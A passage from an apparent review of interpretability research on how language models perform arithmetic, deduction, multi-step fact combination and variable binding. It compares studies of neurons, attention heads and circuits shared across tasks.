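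Setting the 28 neurons to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Disabling all the other neurons in layer 18 reduced it only to 86%, mostly because of errors on sums of two large numbers, so the researchers probably missed some neurons with long periods. They studied only one model and only forward addition, not questions such as "four months before July". A much smaller model trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, also uses periodic features. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports that the input to that model's neurons closely matches a sum of two cosine waves, one for each number.

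The heuristics account and the periodic account overlap considerably. A neuron that is active when the sum leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 is a heuristic in the first account and part of a circle in the second. Nikankin and colleagues argue that periodic features are only part of the mechanism, since other neurons respond to ranges or digit patterns. But the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests a loose collection of approximations, whereas the 28 neurons in layer 18 work in coordinated groups. A rule about remainders is also exact, so any imprecision comes from how reliably a neuron applies it and how strongly the neuron favours the right token.

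### Rough size and last digit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) reached similar conclusions by a different method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, and approximated its MLPs with 30 million features, most of which are easier to interpret than neurons. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph showing which features affect which others, then tested the graph's predictions by altering the original model.

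For 36 + 59, the graph contains two main paths. One combines the approximate sizes of the numbers and gives "about 92". The other uses only the last digits, through a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which makes answers ending in 5 more likely. Together they give 95. When the team suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the wrong last digit. The last-digit path resembles the circle of period 10, and the approximate path resembles the range heuristics in Llama.

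The same last-digit feature is active in text that contains no explicit sum. One example is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year of publication. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

Model accuracy depends on how a problem is written. Llama 3 8B solved 75% of a set of multiplication problems when they were written in symbols, 97% when written as Python code and 65% when written as word problems. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) looked for neurons that were important in all three formats. When the model solved a problem in one format but not in another, they copied these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed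 one. Copying the activations of about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% of those in multiplication. Copying activations from the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that most failures happen because the shared circuit is in the wrong state, not because the model uses a separate circuit for each format. However, the copied activations come from a run that solved the same problem, so they probably contain the answer. Copying them could correct the error even if it began earlier, for instance in the attention heads that deliver the numbers. The experiment is good evidence that the formats share late-layer neurons that produce the answer, but weaker evidence about where the failures begin.

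### Deduction in small models

A two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and no MLPs can learn to follow a chain of rules. In *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2026) gave such a model five rules, such as A → B and B → C, in random order, and asked whether another rule, such as A → F, follows from them. They trained it to write out the chain of rules before answering. After training on 3,072 of about 469 billion possible examples, it reached about 100% accuracy on new problems.

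The model is small enough to trace each step:

1. To complete a rule that begins with A, the first layer copies A to the position where the model will write the next letter. The head in the second layer finds the given rule that starts with A, and retrieves its conclusion, B.
2. To continue the chain, the second layer looks for a rule that starts with B and makes it the next one.
3. To reach a verdict, the model checks whether the conclusion in the question appears at the end of a rule in the chain it has written.

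The first two steps closely resemble the induction circuit that continues repeated text. In both, the second-layer head placed over 99% of its attention on the correct source.

Without writing out the steps, even a six-layer model only memorised its training examples and guessed on new ones. A smaller model learned the task from an earlier version of the data, also without the steps, but it did so by counting letters, because the false examples always contained one extra letter.

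Other small models can chain rules internally. Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer to find the path from the root of a tree to a given leaf. Before it writes the first node, the model works backwards from the leaf, climbing one level per layer. When the path has more steps than the model has layers, the model appears to work on several partial paths in parallel and join them in its last layers. Maltoni and Ferrara removed a bias from the data, repeated the training and confirmed the main findings.

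### Deduction in large models

Small models show what a transformer can learn, but large models trained on ordinary text may work differently. Maltoni and Ferrara review several studies of large models. In "A Implies B", Hong and colleagues (2025) examined versions of Mistral and Gemma on problems with two rules and five variables, and found separate sub-circuits for retrieving information, processing it and producing the answer. Kim and colleagues (2025) studied syllogisms, arguments in which two premises share a term, such as "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C". They found broadly similar circuits in several model families, but knowledge from training contaminated the reasoning. The models in such studies often solve only 70–80% of the problems, and Maltoni and Ferrara caution that an apparent logical procedure could be a sophisticated statistical shortcut.

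Those problems require only a step or two and a short answer. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) studied five models that write out longer deductions. A problem might state that A, K and F are true, that A implies D, and that F and K together imply E. At each step, the model selects a known fact, decides whether to add another, and chooses a rule. The models' predictions were least certain at these three decisions, so the researchers looked for the attention heads behind each one. They made pairs of prompts that differed in a fact or rule and therefore required different decisions, then patched the heads' outputs from one prompt into the other.

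For each decision, about 3% of the heads (30 of 1,024 in Llama 3.1 8B) had most of the effect. Across the models, patching these heads restored nearly all of the difference between the two prompts for selecting a fact or a rule, and 60–85% for deciding whether to add another fact. One head in Llama accounted for about 30% of the effect on rule selection. Heads that read the facts and rules lie in earlier layers and mostly have much smaller individual effects. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that many of them carry the same information, so others compensate when one fails.

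Setting the main heads for all three decisions to zero, about 3% of all heads, reduced the accuracy of individual steps to almost zero. Removing the same number of random heads from the same layers reduced it far less. With the main heads set to zero, the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 on two public tests of deduction, ProntoQA and ProofWriter, fell to 35% and 41%, close to chance. The models often still formatted their steps correctly, but the steps were wrong.

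Performance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell, though by less, so the heads are important for deduction but also contribute to other tasks. Zeroing heads can also push a network into states that never occur normally, so some of the drop in performance may be unrelated to reasoning.

### Combining two facts

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The attribution graph that Lindsey and colleagues drew contains two routes to this answer. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". The other route is a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

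Interventions in the original model confirmed that the intermediate step affects the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Suppressing the Dallas features led it to name other state capitals, while suppressing the features for naming a capital led to answers that were not capitals.

This is one of the method's successes, but the researchers say attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) worked directly with the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B instead of a replacement model. They found small groups of neurons that link a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by altering them. This eases the worry that the Texas step is a product of the replacement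 model.

The intermediate answer, here Texas, is often called the bridge entity. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes how Biran and colleagues (2024) traced many errors to a late first step. If the model identifies Texas only in a late layer, it may already have passed the layers that could retrieve the capital. Biran and colleagues copied the late activations back into an earlier layer and reran the rest of the model, which corrected some of these errors. This suggests that the model had the second fact but identified the bridge entity too late to retrieve it.

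Models can also fail after finding the bridge entity in time. In one study that Pan and colleagues review, Llama 2 models reliably recalled the bridge entity but often did not use it in the second step. In another, models sometimes represented the bridge entity so strongly that it outweighed the final answer, which would be like answering "Texas" instead of "Austin".

A model can look better at combining facts than it is if it answers some questions through direct associations. When researchers removed questions that a model could answer this way, performance fell by nearly a factor of three. The training data may explain why models rely on such shortcuts. Small transformers trained on symbolic facts first memorise combinations, and develop a general circuit for combining facts only after much more training. They develop this circuit faster when the data contains many combined facts for each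 single fact, but ordinary text often contains too few.

### Shortcuts in multi-step arithmetic

Arithmetic with made-up variables avoids the problem of memorised facts. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer version of GPT-2 on problems such as "a = 7 + 2, b = a + 5, b?" The model had to answer without writing intermediate results.

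When every problem listed its steps in the order they had to be calculated, the model learned to work through them. It solved all new problems of up to five steps, the longest in its training data, and 99% of those with six and nearly 90% of those with seven. Patching showed information about each intermediate result moving to later positions and deeper layers as the calculation advanced. When the researchers prevented each token from attending to anything before the current step, the model failed completely, which fits the view that each step uses the result of the previous one.

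When the steps came in random order, accuracy fell as the number of steps increased. The model had learned to combine the numbers directly, without working out the value of each variable. This works for addition, because 7, 2 and 5 give the same total in any order. It fails if the second step is "b = 20 − a", because both the 7 and the 2 must be subtracted, even though the 2 follows a plus sign. Lin and colleagues found the same weakness in leading large models of the time when they answered without writing out their steps. A transformer can therefore learn the stepwise mechanism, but varied training data can lead it to learn a simpler rule that works only on some problems.

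### Comparing the mechanisms stage by stage

All three kinds of reasoning involve gathering inputs, transforming them and writing an answer. The evidence for each stage is uneven.

| Stage | Arithmetic | Deduction | Combining facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather inputs | A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the equals sign | Heads in earlier layers read facts and rules, with many apparent backups | Attribution graphs show which features matter, but do not explain why attention moves them |
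| Transform | MLP neurons respond to ranges, remainders and digit patterns | Attention looks up the next rule in a small model; in large models, a few heads drive each decision | Neurons or features link the city to its state, then to the capital |
| Write the answer | Late MLPs raise the scores of suitable numbers | Heads just before the next token favour a particular fact or rule | Late features favour the name of the capital |

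Patching experiments show that attention gathers the inputs in both arithmetic and deduction. Interventions also show that components late in the calculation make the final answer more likely, whether the model is doing arithmetic, deducing or combining facts. However, both similarities would probably also appear in tasks that need no reasoning.

A more informative similarity is that later parts of the model use intermediate results, even substituted ones, to produce the answer. Replacing the intermediate result Texas with California changes the answer to Sacramento, and inserting the sum 14 while a model answers a question about months changes the answer to February. Because these experiments used different models, they show that the computation is organised similarly but cannot show that the same components carry it out.

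The biggest apparent difference is in the middle stage, where arithmetic depends on MLP neurons and deduction on attention heads. Part of this difference comes from which components researchers studied. Nguyen and colleagues patched only attention heads, on the grounds that MLPs mainly store facts, and the small model that Maltoni and Ferrara explained in most detail had no MLPs. The result from that small model shows that attention alone can follow a chain of rules. To find out whether large models also use MLP neurons for deduction, researchers would have to apply the neuron-level tests used for arithmetic to deductive problems.

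Other similarities are so far only analogies. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that their findings could apply to other reasoning tasks, but they tested only arithmetic. Nguyen and colleagues remark that models match rule conditions in earlier layers than they select rules, as a person would check a rule before applying it. But the model makes these decisions at different tokens, so the order of the layers may not be the order of steps in one calculation. Pan and colleagues discuss factual and arithmetic shortcuts together. Both let the model skip an intermediate result, but a memorised link between Dallas and Austin otherwise has little in common with a rule that adds numbers in any order.

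## Do different kinds of reasoning use the same parts of a language model?

Researchers have mostly used different models and methods to study arithmetic, deduction and the combining of facts. To find out whether one model uses the same components for several of these, they have to apply a single method to many tasks in that model. Several groups have now done this, and they agree that grammar and arithmetic rely largely on different components. Their results don't show how much two kinds of reasoning, such as arithmetic and deduction, share components.

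### Four domains taken from neuroscience

In the largest comparison, Han and colleagues located the most important neurons for 46 tasks in six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They grouped the tasks into four domains for which the human brain has distinct networks: language, formal reasoning, social reasoning (about what others believe or feel) and physical reasoning. Neuroscientists call the formal reasoning network the multiple-demand network.

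Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano recount in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* that patients who had lost most of their grammar could still do arithmetic with nested structure, which is part of the case for separating language from the other domains. The multiple-demand network matches its domain, formal reasoning, less closely because it is also active in many other kinds of demanding task. Nobody has measured brain responses to many of the 46 tasks, so Han and colleagues call their assignment of tasks to networks a hypothesis.

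In an arithmetic task, a pair of contrasting prompts might be "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". In a social pair, Ali wins a competition in one prompt and loses it in the other, and the model must say how Ali feels. In a physical pair, a torch shines on charcoal or on polished steel, and the model must say whether the surface absorbs or reflects the light. The researchers kept only pairs where the model answered both prompts correctly.

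They then compared the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. The average overlap (IoU) was 12.9% for two tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks from different domains. For sets of equal size, this means that two tasks share roughly 23% of their top neurons within a domain and 6% across domains. Disabling one task's top neurons lowered accuracy on another task by an average of 25.9 points if both came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points if they did not. This pattern held in all six models.

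| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

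Formal reasoning has by far the most tasks and makes up about two-thirds of the within-domain pairs, so it raises the average within-domain loss. If all four domains counted equally, that average would be about 19 points. Language shows the clearest double dissociation. Disabling its neurons barely affected the other domains, and language tasks lost only 0.4 points when the other domains' neurons were disabled. Social reasoning shows the weakest separation. Its tasks lost 7.9 points when the neurons of other social tasks were disabled and 3.7 points when those of other domains were disabled, a difference that was not statistically significant.

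Han and colleagues suggest that models separate these domains because this prevents interference. To predict the end of a detective novel, a model may have to track the grammar, the suspects' motives and the path of a bullet at once, and these computations could disrupt one another if they shared neurons. Training could also cause interference, since an update that improves physical reasoning might damage neurons used for social reasoning. The explanation is plausible, but the experiments show only that the separation exists in trained models and do not test what produced it.

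### Could the prompts explain the grouping?

Tasks within a domain also use similar words. Physical tasks mention objects and materials, for example, and social tasks mention people and feelings. A method that responded only to vocabulary might therefore group the tasks the same way.

To check this, Han and colleagues had an algorithm sort the tasks into four clusters by neuron overlap, without telling it the domains. They compared the clusters with the domains using the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for identical groupings. Clustering by neuron overlap scored 0.78, while clustering by prompt similarity scored only 0.39 with the best of four similarity measures. Tasks from the same domain also overlapped more than the similarity of their prompts predicted. This extra overlap was only about a third as large with sentence embeddings, which capture the meaning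 of whole sentences, as with any of the three simpler measures, so some of the grouping probably comes from what the prompts are about.

The researchers also repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small, which can do most of the language tasks but fails at the reasoning tasks, where it usually preferred the same answer for both prompts in a pair. Overlap within domains was still 2.7 times the overlap across domains, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6. The prompts and the method therefore do not produce the full pattern by themselves. But GPT-2 small has less than a hundredth of the parameters of the smallest model in the main experiment, and differs from it in much more than reasoning ability.

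Prompt format is harder to rule out. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, which puts two solved examples before the question, and three of the social tasks use a similar one. Neurons that respond to this format could contribute to the overlap among physical tasks, and may also help explain why physical reasoning has the most overlap with other domains.

### Arithmetic and logic in the formal domain

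The formal domain is the most relevant to whether arithmetic and deduction share components, because it contains both. Of its 20 tasks, nine are in arithmetic, four in logic, and seven in code and simple algorithms. Han and colleagues report an average overlap of 14.2% for the whole domain but give no separate figure for arithmetic and logic. They give arithmetic and code as an example of different tasks that share many neurons.

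The average is weak evidence about how much arithmetic and logic overlap. The twenty tasks form 190 pairs, and only 36 pair an arithmetic task with a logic task. Even if those 36 had no overlap, the overall average would still be 14.2% if the other pairs averaged 17.5%. Some of the other pairs probably overlap heavily, because eight of the nine arithmetic tasks are four types of problem, each written once in symbols and once in words.

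The clusters do not settle the question either. If the algorithm had grouped all four logic tasks with physical reasoning and placed every other task in its proper domain, the adjusted Rand index would have been about 0.75, almost as high as the 0.78 that the researchers obtained.

Another problem is that in three of the four logic tasks, both prompts in a pair contain the same premises and the same two possible conclusions, and differ only in whether they ask which conclusion is right or which is wrong. A neuron that represents the valid conclusion could respond identically to both prompts and so receive no score. The method would instead favour neurons that register "right" or "wrong" and use this to choose an answer. But in most of the arithmetic pairs, one of the numbers changes, which changes the result of the calculation. Even a precise figure for the overlap between arithmetic and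 logic would therefore not be a direct comparison of calculation and deduction.

The 46 tasks also include none about the relative positions of objects and none that require the model to combine two stored facts, as in the question about Dallas and its state capital.

A smaller study gives a reason to doubt that formal reasoning is uniform. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) extracted circuits for simple arithmetic and for choosing a plausible year in sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18". Both tasks depend on the size of numbers, but their circuits did not overlap especially strongly in Llama 3 8B, the only model in which the researchers compared them. One difference may be that a sum has a single right answer, while any year from 1843 to 1899 is a plausible end for the war.

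### Grammar and the uses of language

Hanna and colleagues mainly asked whether models separate the form of language from its uses. They compared ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks tested grammar or vocabulary, such as giving the plural of an invented word. The other five used language for another purpose, such as recalling a capital city or keeping track of which box contains an apple.

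The overlap between circuits did not clearly separate grammar and vocabulary tasks from the other tasks. The median intersection over union (IoU) of circuit edges was 0.15 for pairs of grammar or vocabulary tasks, and 0.11 for both pairs of other tasks and mixed pairs. Only a few groups of tasks had notably higher overlap. Naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country had an overlap of 0.43, and three tasks that involve keeping track of people or objects averaged 0.27.

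The divide was clearer when the researchers tested how well one task's circuit supported another task. Median cross-task faithfulness was 0.11 between grammar or vocabulary tasks and 0.14 between the others, but only 0.01 to 0.05 for mixed pairs. Hanna and colleagues consider this measure more informative because it gives more weight to more important components. But a score of 0.14 means that a typical circuit for a task outside grammar and vocabulary recovers only about a seventh of the model's performance on another such task, which is little evidence that these tasks all share a mechanism.

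All the circuits shared a core. Every circuit included all of the model's MLP blocks, and the edges that appeared in every circuit mostly connected one MLP to another, at all depths of the network. Removing this core shrank the circuits to half their size or less, but lowered the median overlap between them only from 0.11 to 0.10. The core could be general machinery that the model needs for any text, or it could be an effect of treating each MLP block as a single component.

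### Language and arithmetic

Grammar and arithmetic tasks differ in many ways at once, including the vocabulary, the form of the answer and the need to calculate. Kisako and colleagues designed tasks that vary these factors separately, and extracted edge circuits for them in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. In one task, the model calculates "2 * 1 + 3". In another, it calculates the same expression in words, "two times one plus three", and in a third, it spells out the expression without calculating it.

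The table gives the faithfulness of several circuits in Qwen3-8B. Each row is a circuit, and each column is a task the researchers tested it on.

| Circuit for | Calculating with digits | Calculating with number words | Spelling out | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating with digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Calculating with number words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 |
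| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Finding the first operation | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 |

The two calculation circuits are nearly interchangeable, and neither works for subject-verb agreement. The separation is less complete in the other direction, since the agreement circuit scores 0.24 on calculation, 40% of the calculation circuit's own score. This is probably a baseline score, because the circuits for two other language tasks score 0.23 and 0.29 on calculation.

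Kisako and colleagues conclude that circuits reflect the ability a task requires more than the wording of the input. The spelling-out circuit fits this view poorly, because it does no calculation but achieves 80% of the calculation circuit's score. It may include edges that spelling out does not need, which would be consistent with smaller versions of the circuit transferring less well. Some transfer is also to be expected because both tasks require the model to read the numbers and operators.

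Another pair of tasks tests an old idea from linguistics, that sentences and arithmetic expressions have the same kind of nested structure. In "cute cat sleeps", the first two words belong together, much as 2 * 3 does in "2 * 3 + 1". Experiments have found that processing structure in one domain can influence how people process it in the other. The researchers asked models which part of an expression to calculate first, and which word heads the innermost phrase of a short sentence. In Qwen3-8B, the sentence circuit had a faithfulness of 0.18 on the arithmetic task, compared with 0.57 for the arithmetic circuit. On the sentence task, the arithmetic circuit scored 0.14 and the sentence circuit scored 0.69.

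The researchers take this as a lack of evidence for a shared parsing circuit. But in the sentence prompt they ask for "the head word of the lowest constituent", which is a question about grammatical theory. A model could group words correctly whenever it reads a sentence and still answer this question in some other way. So a shared mechanism for building nested structure could exist without appearing in these circuits.

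The circuit for finding the first operation is also no better at calculation than the circuit for subject–verb agreement. If models worked out the order of operations before calculating, we would expect the first circuit to transfer better to calculation. Kisako and colleagues suggest that models may instead process several terms at once, which would fit the account of arithmetic as a bag of heuristics.

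### Digits and number words

De Varda, Pandey and colleagues reach a seemingly different result on digits and number words in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. They gave 13 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the same 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87% with digits, 36% in English, 18% in Spanish and 7% in Italian. The overlap between the circuits for digits and words followed the same order, with an average IoU of 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian.

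An overlap of 0.145 looks low for circuits that Kisako and colleagues found nearly interchangeable. Four models appear in both studies, so the choice of models cannot explain the difference, but the methods differ in several ways.

| | Kisako and colleagues | de Varda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Edges between attention heads, MLP blocks, input and output | Individual MLP neurons |
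| Part of the prompt | All tokens | The last token only |
| Contrasting prompt | A different expression | The same numbers with plus and minus exchanged |
| Problems | Three numbers, none above 50 | Two or three numbers with two or three digits each |
| Accuracy in English words | 77% in Qwen3-8B, 85% in Llama 3.1 8B | A median of 36% |
| Main evidence of similarity | How well one circuit supports the other task | The share of neurons in common |

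Much of the disagreement comes from the difference shown in the last row. Kisako and colleagues call the overlap between the two calculation circuits high only relative to other pairs, because the scores are generally low. They base their case largely on cross-task faithfulness. De Varda and colleagues did not measure whether the digit circuit could perform the task in words. Circuits that share few components can still perform each other's tasks, as Nikankin and colleagues found with text and images.

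The choice of components further widens the gap between the figures, because the edges into and out of an MLP block can match while the neurons inside it differ. Searching only at the last token also focuses the search on neurons close to the answer. Some of those neurons have to differ if the model answers "66" in one format and "sixty-six" in the other.

Finally, the models in the second study got most of the word problems wrong. De Varda and colleagues based each circuit on the model's answers, right or wrong, so the low average overlap partly reflects runs in which the model failed to use its arithmetic ability. Overlap with the digit circuit was higher in models that did better on English problems (a correlation of 0.75) and Spanish ones (0.58), but the correlation for Italian (0.47) was not statistically significant. An IoU of 0.145 is also well above chance. The two studies are therefore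 compatible. Models can use a common arithmetic mechanism for digits and number words, but they use it less reliably when the problem is in words.

For each word problem, de Varda and colleagues added up the attribution scores of the neurons in the digit circuit to estimate how much the model relied on that circuit. The total was higher for problems the model solved than for those it failed, and the median correlation between the total and success was 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian. The model almost always failed when the total was low, and often but not always succeeded when it was high.

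Because attribution scores are estimates, the researchers checked them by patching. They gave the model a problem with its signs exchanged, inserted the digit circuit's activations from the original problem, and measured how far the model's preference shifted back towards the original answer. The shift was generally larger on problems the model could solve, and its size predicted success much better than the shift from patching random neurons did. This confirms that the circuit affects the answer on those problems, but not that activating it on a failed problem would correct the mistake.

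In Llama 3.1 8B, the digit circuit predicted success about as well as or better than probes trained to predict it. The model's uncertainty about its next token, a simpler signal, predicted success slightly better than the circuit in English and much better in Spanish and Italian, but the circuit still added information beyond uncertainty. De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet explain why overlap predicts success, and that knowing which neurons two formats share does not reveal what those neurons compute.

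### Earlier evidence for reuse

Some older work found far more sharing. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model. In one, the Mary and John task, the model had to name the person who receives an object. In the other, it read a list of coloured objects and had to give the colour of one of them. The circuits for the two tasks shared 25 of 32 attention heads (78%).

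Both tasks require the model to choose one word from several candidates in the prompt and copy it. In both, early heads detect that a name or object has appeared twice, and late heads copy the answer. The main difference is in between, where a few heads direct the copying heads away from the repeated name in the Mary and John task, and other heads direct them towards the right object in the colour task. When the researchers made the heads from the Mary and John task suppress the wrong colours, accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. The copying heads paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the circuit for the first task.

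The overlap is high partly because Merullo and colleagues picked a colour task that seemed to need a similar strategy. Their circuit for naming capital cities shared only a quarter of its components with the other two, mostly heads that copy the answer. Their circuit for choosing a later year shared about a fifth.

They also took a preliminary look at larger versions of GPT-2. The two original tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But several of the XL heads that were important for the Mary and John task played the same role in the colour task, though they were outside its top ten. Larger models have more interchangeable routes from the prompt to the answer, so two tasks can follow the same steps through different heads. If this continued at larger scales, low overlap in a model with 100 billion parameters would be weak evidence against a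 shared algorithm. However, Han and colleagues found no steady decline in overlap as models grew. Within-domain overlap was 11.1% in their smallest model and 12.5% in their largest.

Reuse is also easier to find when tasks share a structure by design. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2025) compared circuits for ten operations that edit strings of symbols, and found that circuits for similar operations overlapped and could partly perform each other's tasks. Neither this study nor the one on GPT-2 compares types of reasoning as different as deduction and arithmetic.

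### Is "module" the right word?

Han and colleagues describe the organisation they found as modular. A module is ordinarily a part that can fail without stopping the rest, and whose contents belong together. The ablation results support the first half of this definition for the most important neurons, but less so for larger sets. In Qwen2.5-32B, disabling a task's top 0.1% of neurons lowered scores on tasks in other domains by about 2 points. Disabling the top 5% lowered them by about 17 points, and lowered scores on tasks in the same domain by 43.

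The second half is more doubtful. Two tasks in the same domain share only 23% of their top neurons, which hardly makes them parts of a single unit if two domains that share 6% count as separate. But even two circuits for the same task rarely match closely, and Han and colleagues did not report how much such circuits overlap, so it is difficult to judge whether an overlap of 12.9% is high or low.

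The IoU of 3.0% between domains is still roughly 60 times the 0.05% or so expected from random sets of the same size. These shared neurons could do some general reasoning, or they could only help the model choose between possible answers. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that attention heads selected on a symbolic task also affected a version in ordinary language. Both versions asked for a yes or no, so the study could not separate shared weighing of evidence from shared handling of the answer. Shared answer handling could also explain some of the overlap within the formal domain, where every arithmetic task ends in a number.

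Han and colleagues also counted only MLP neurons, so they would have missed any sharing of attention heads, such as the heads that select facts and rules in deduction. For example, physical and social reasoning could use the same heads to find the relevant part of a story but different neurons to interpret it.

"Specialisation" is a safer word than "module" because it allows for degrees. The neurons that matter most for a task tend to be specific to its broad domain. This is evidence against a single set of neurons doing all reasoning, but a model could still use a common algorithm by running the same steps in different neurons for each domain.

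## Are there basic operations that many kinds of reasoning reuse?

Two circuits that mostly differ can still share a few components. In GPT-2 Medium, for example, the circuits for naming capital cities and for the Mary and John task have few components in common, but both use attention heads that copy the answer. Many types of reasoning could therefore reuse small operations, such as copying a word or keeping track of which colour belongs to which shape, even if they don't share full circuits.

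The simplest candidate is the induction head, the later head in the circuit that continues repeated text. To identify these heads, researchers repeat a sequence of random tokens and measure how strongly each head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time. Maltoni and Ferrara's small deductive model looked up its rules in nearly the same way as an induction head. But an induction head needs an exact match, so it cannot match details to the right person when a text mentions two people, or continue a pattern with words that have not appeared before.

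### Tags that keep facts apart

Suppose a model reads that Alice's home is the capital of France and Bob's is the capital of Thailand. To say which city Bob lives in, it has to connect Bob with Thailand rather than France, which is called variable binding. Its weights cannot contain this connection, because the text has only just introduced it, so the model must represent it in its activations.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models do this by adding a tag, which they call a binding ID, to the vectors of things that belong together:

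Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here e is an entity (Alice or Bob), a is an attribute (France or Thailand), and k is the number of the pair, starting from 0. The f vectors represent the content, and the b vectors are the tags. Γ is the resulting activation. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the attribute with the same tag number as Bob.

If this is right, exchanging the tags on the two countries should exchange the answers:

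| Token | Original activation | After exchanging the countries' tags |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | f_E(Alice) + b_E(0) | f_E(Alice) + b_E(0) |
| France | f_A(France) + b_A(0) | f_A(France) + b_A(1) |
| Bob | f_E(Bob) + b_E(1) | f_E(Bob) + b_E(1) |
| Thailand | f_A(Thailand) + b_A(1) | f_A(Thailand) + b_A(0) |

France now has Bob's tag number, so the model should answer "Paris" for Bob and "Bangkok" for Alice.

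The tags can't be read directly, but exchanging them requires only their difference, b_A(1) − b_A(0). Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference by averaging the second country's activations over 500 texts and subtracting the first country's average. The names and countries varied across the texts, so their content cancelled out. They then added the difference to the first country's activation and subtracted it from the second's. In LLaMA 30B, a 2023 model from Meta, this reduced accuracy on the original facts from at least 99% to at most 3%. Exchanging the people's tags instead had the same effect, and exchanging both restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

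The first and second countries also appear at different places in the text, so the estimated difference might encode a token's location. To test this, the researchers changed the information the model receives about each token's position. Its answers hardly changed, even when the two names had swapped positions. Later work, reviewed in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), suggests that each pair's tag depends on whether the pair comes first or second, regardless of its exact position.

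The best evidence that tasks share these tags comes from moving them between tasks. Feng and Steinhardt removed the tag differences from texts with three people and three countries, which reduced accuracy to about chance (33%), and then inserted replacements. Accuracy was 88% with the task's own differences and 87% with those from a version that listed all the people before all the countries. It was 80% with differences from a task about fruits, 71% from one about coloured shapes, 47% from one about short biographies, and 31% with random vectors. Unlike a count of shared components, these results show that a model can do one task using representations from another.

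To answer the question about Bob, the model must also use the stored fact that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand. Exchanging the tags therefore changed the result of a simple two-step inference, which connects binding to combining facts. However, most of the tasks are simple lookups, and the researchers found one question-answering task for which the model used a different mechanism.

### Several ways to find the right item

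Most of these experiments used two or three pairs. With longer lists, models rely on a mixture of mechanisms, as Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found by giving models pairs of prompts like these:

- "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"
- "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

The researchers copied the residual stream at the last token of the second prompt into the first. The model's answer then depended on what the copied activations contained. If they contained a position ("the second pair"), the answer would be "jam". If they contained the name in the question ("the pair with Ann"), it would be "ale". If they contained a pointer to the answer, it would be "pie". The researchers call these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms.

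The model needs the reflexive mechanism because tokens can't attend to later tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the position of "Tim" can't receive any information about "tea". To answer "Who loves tea?", the model therefore can't find Tim by looking for a name marked with "tea", and first has to retrieve a pointer to Tim.

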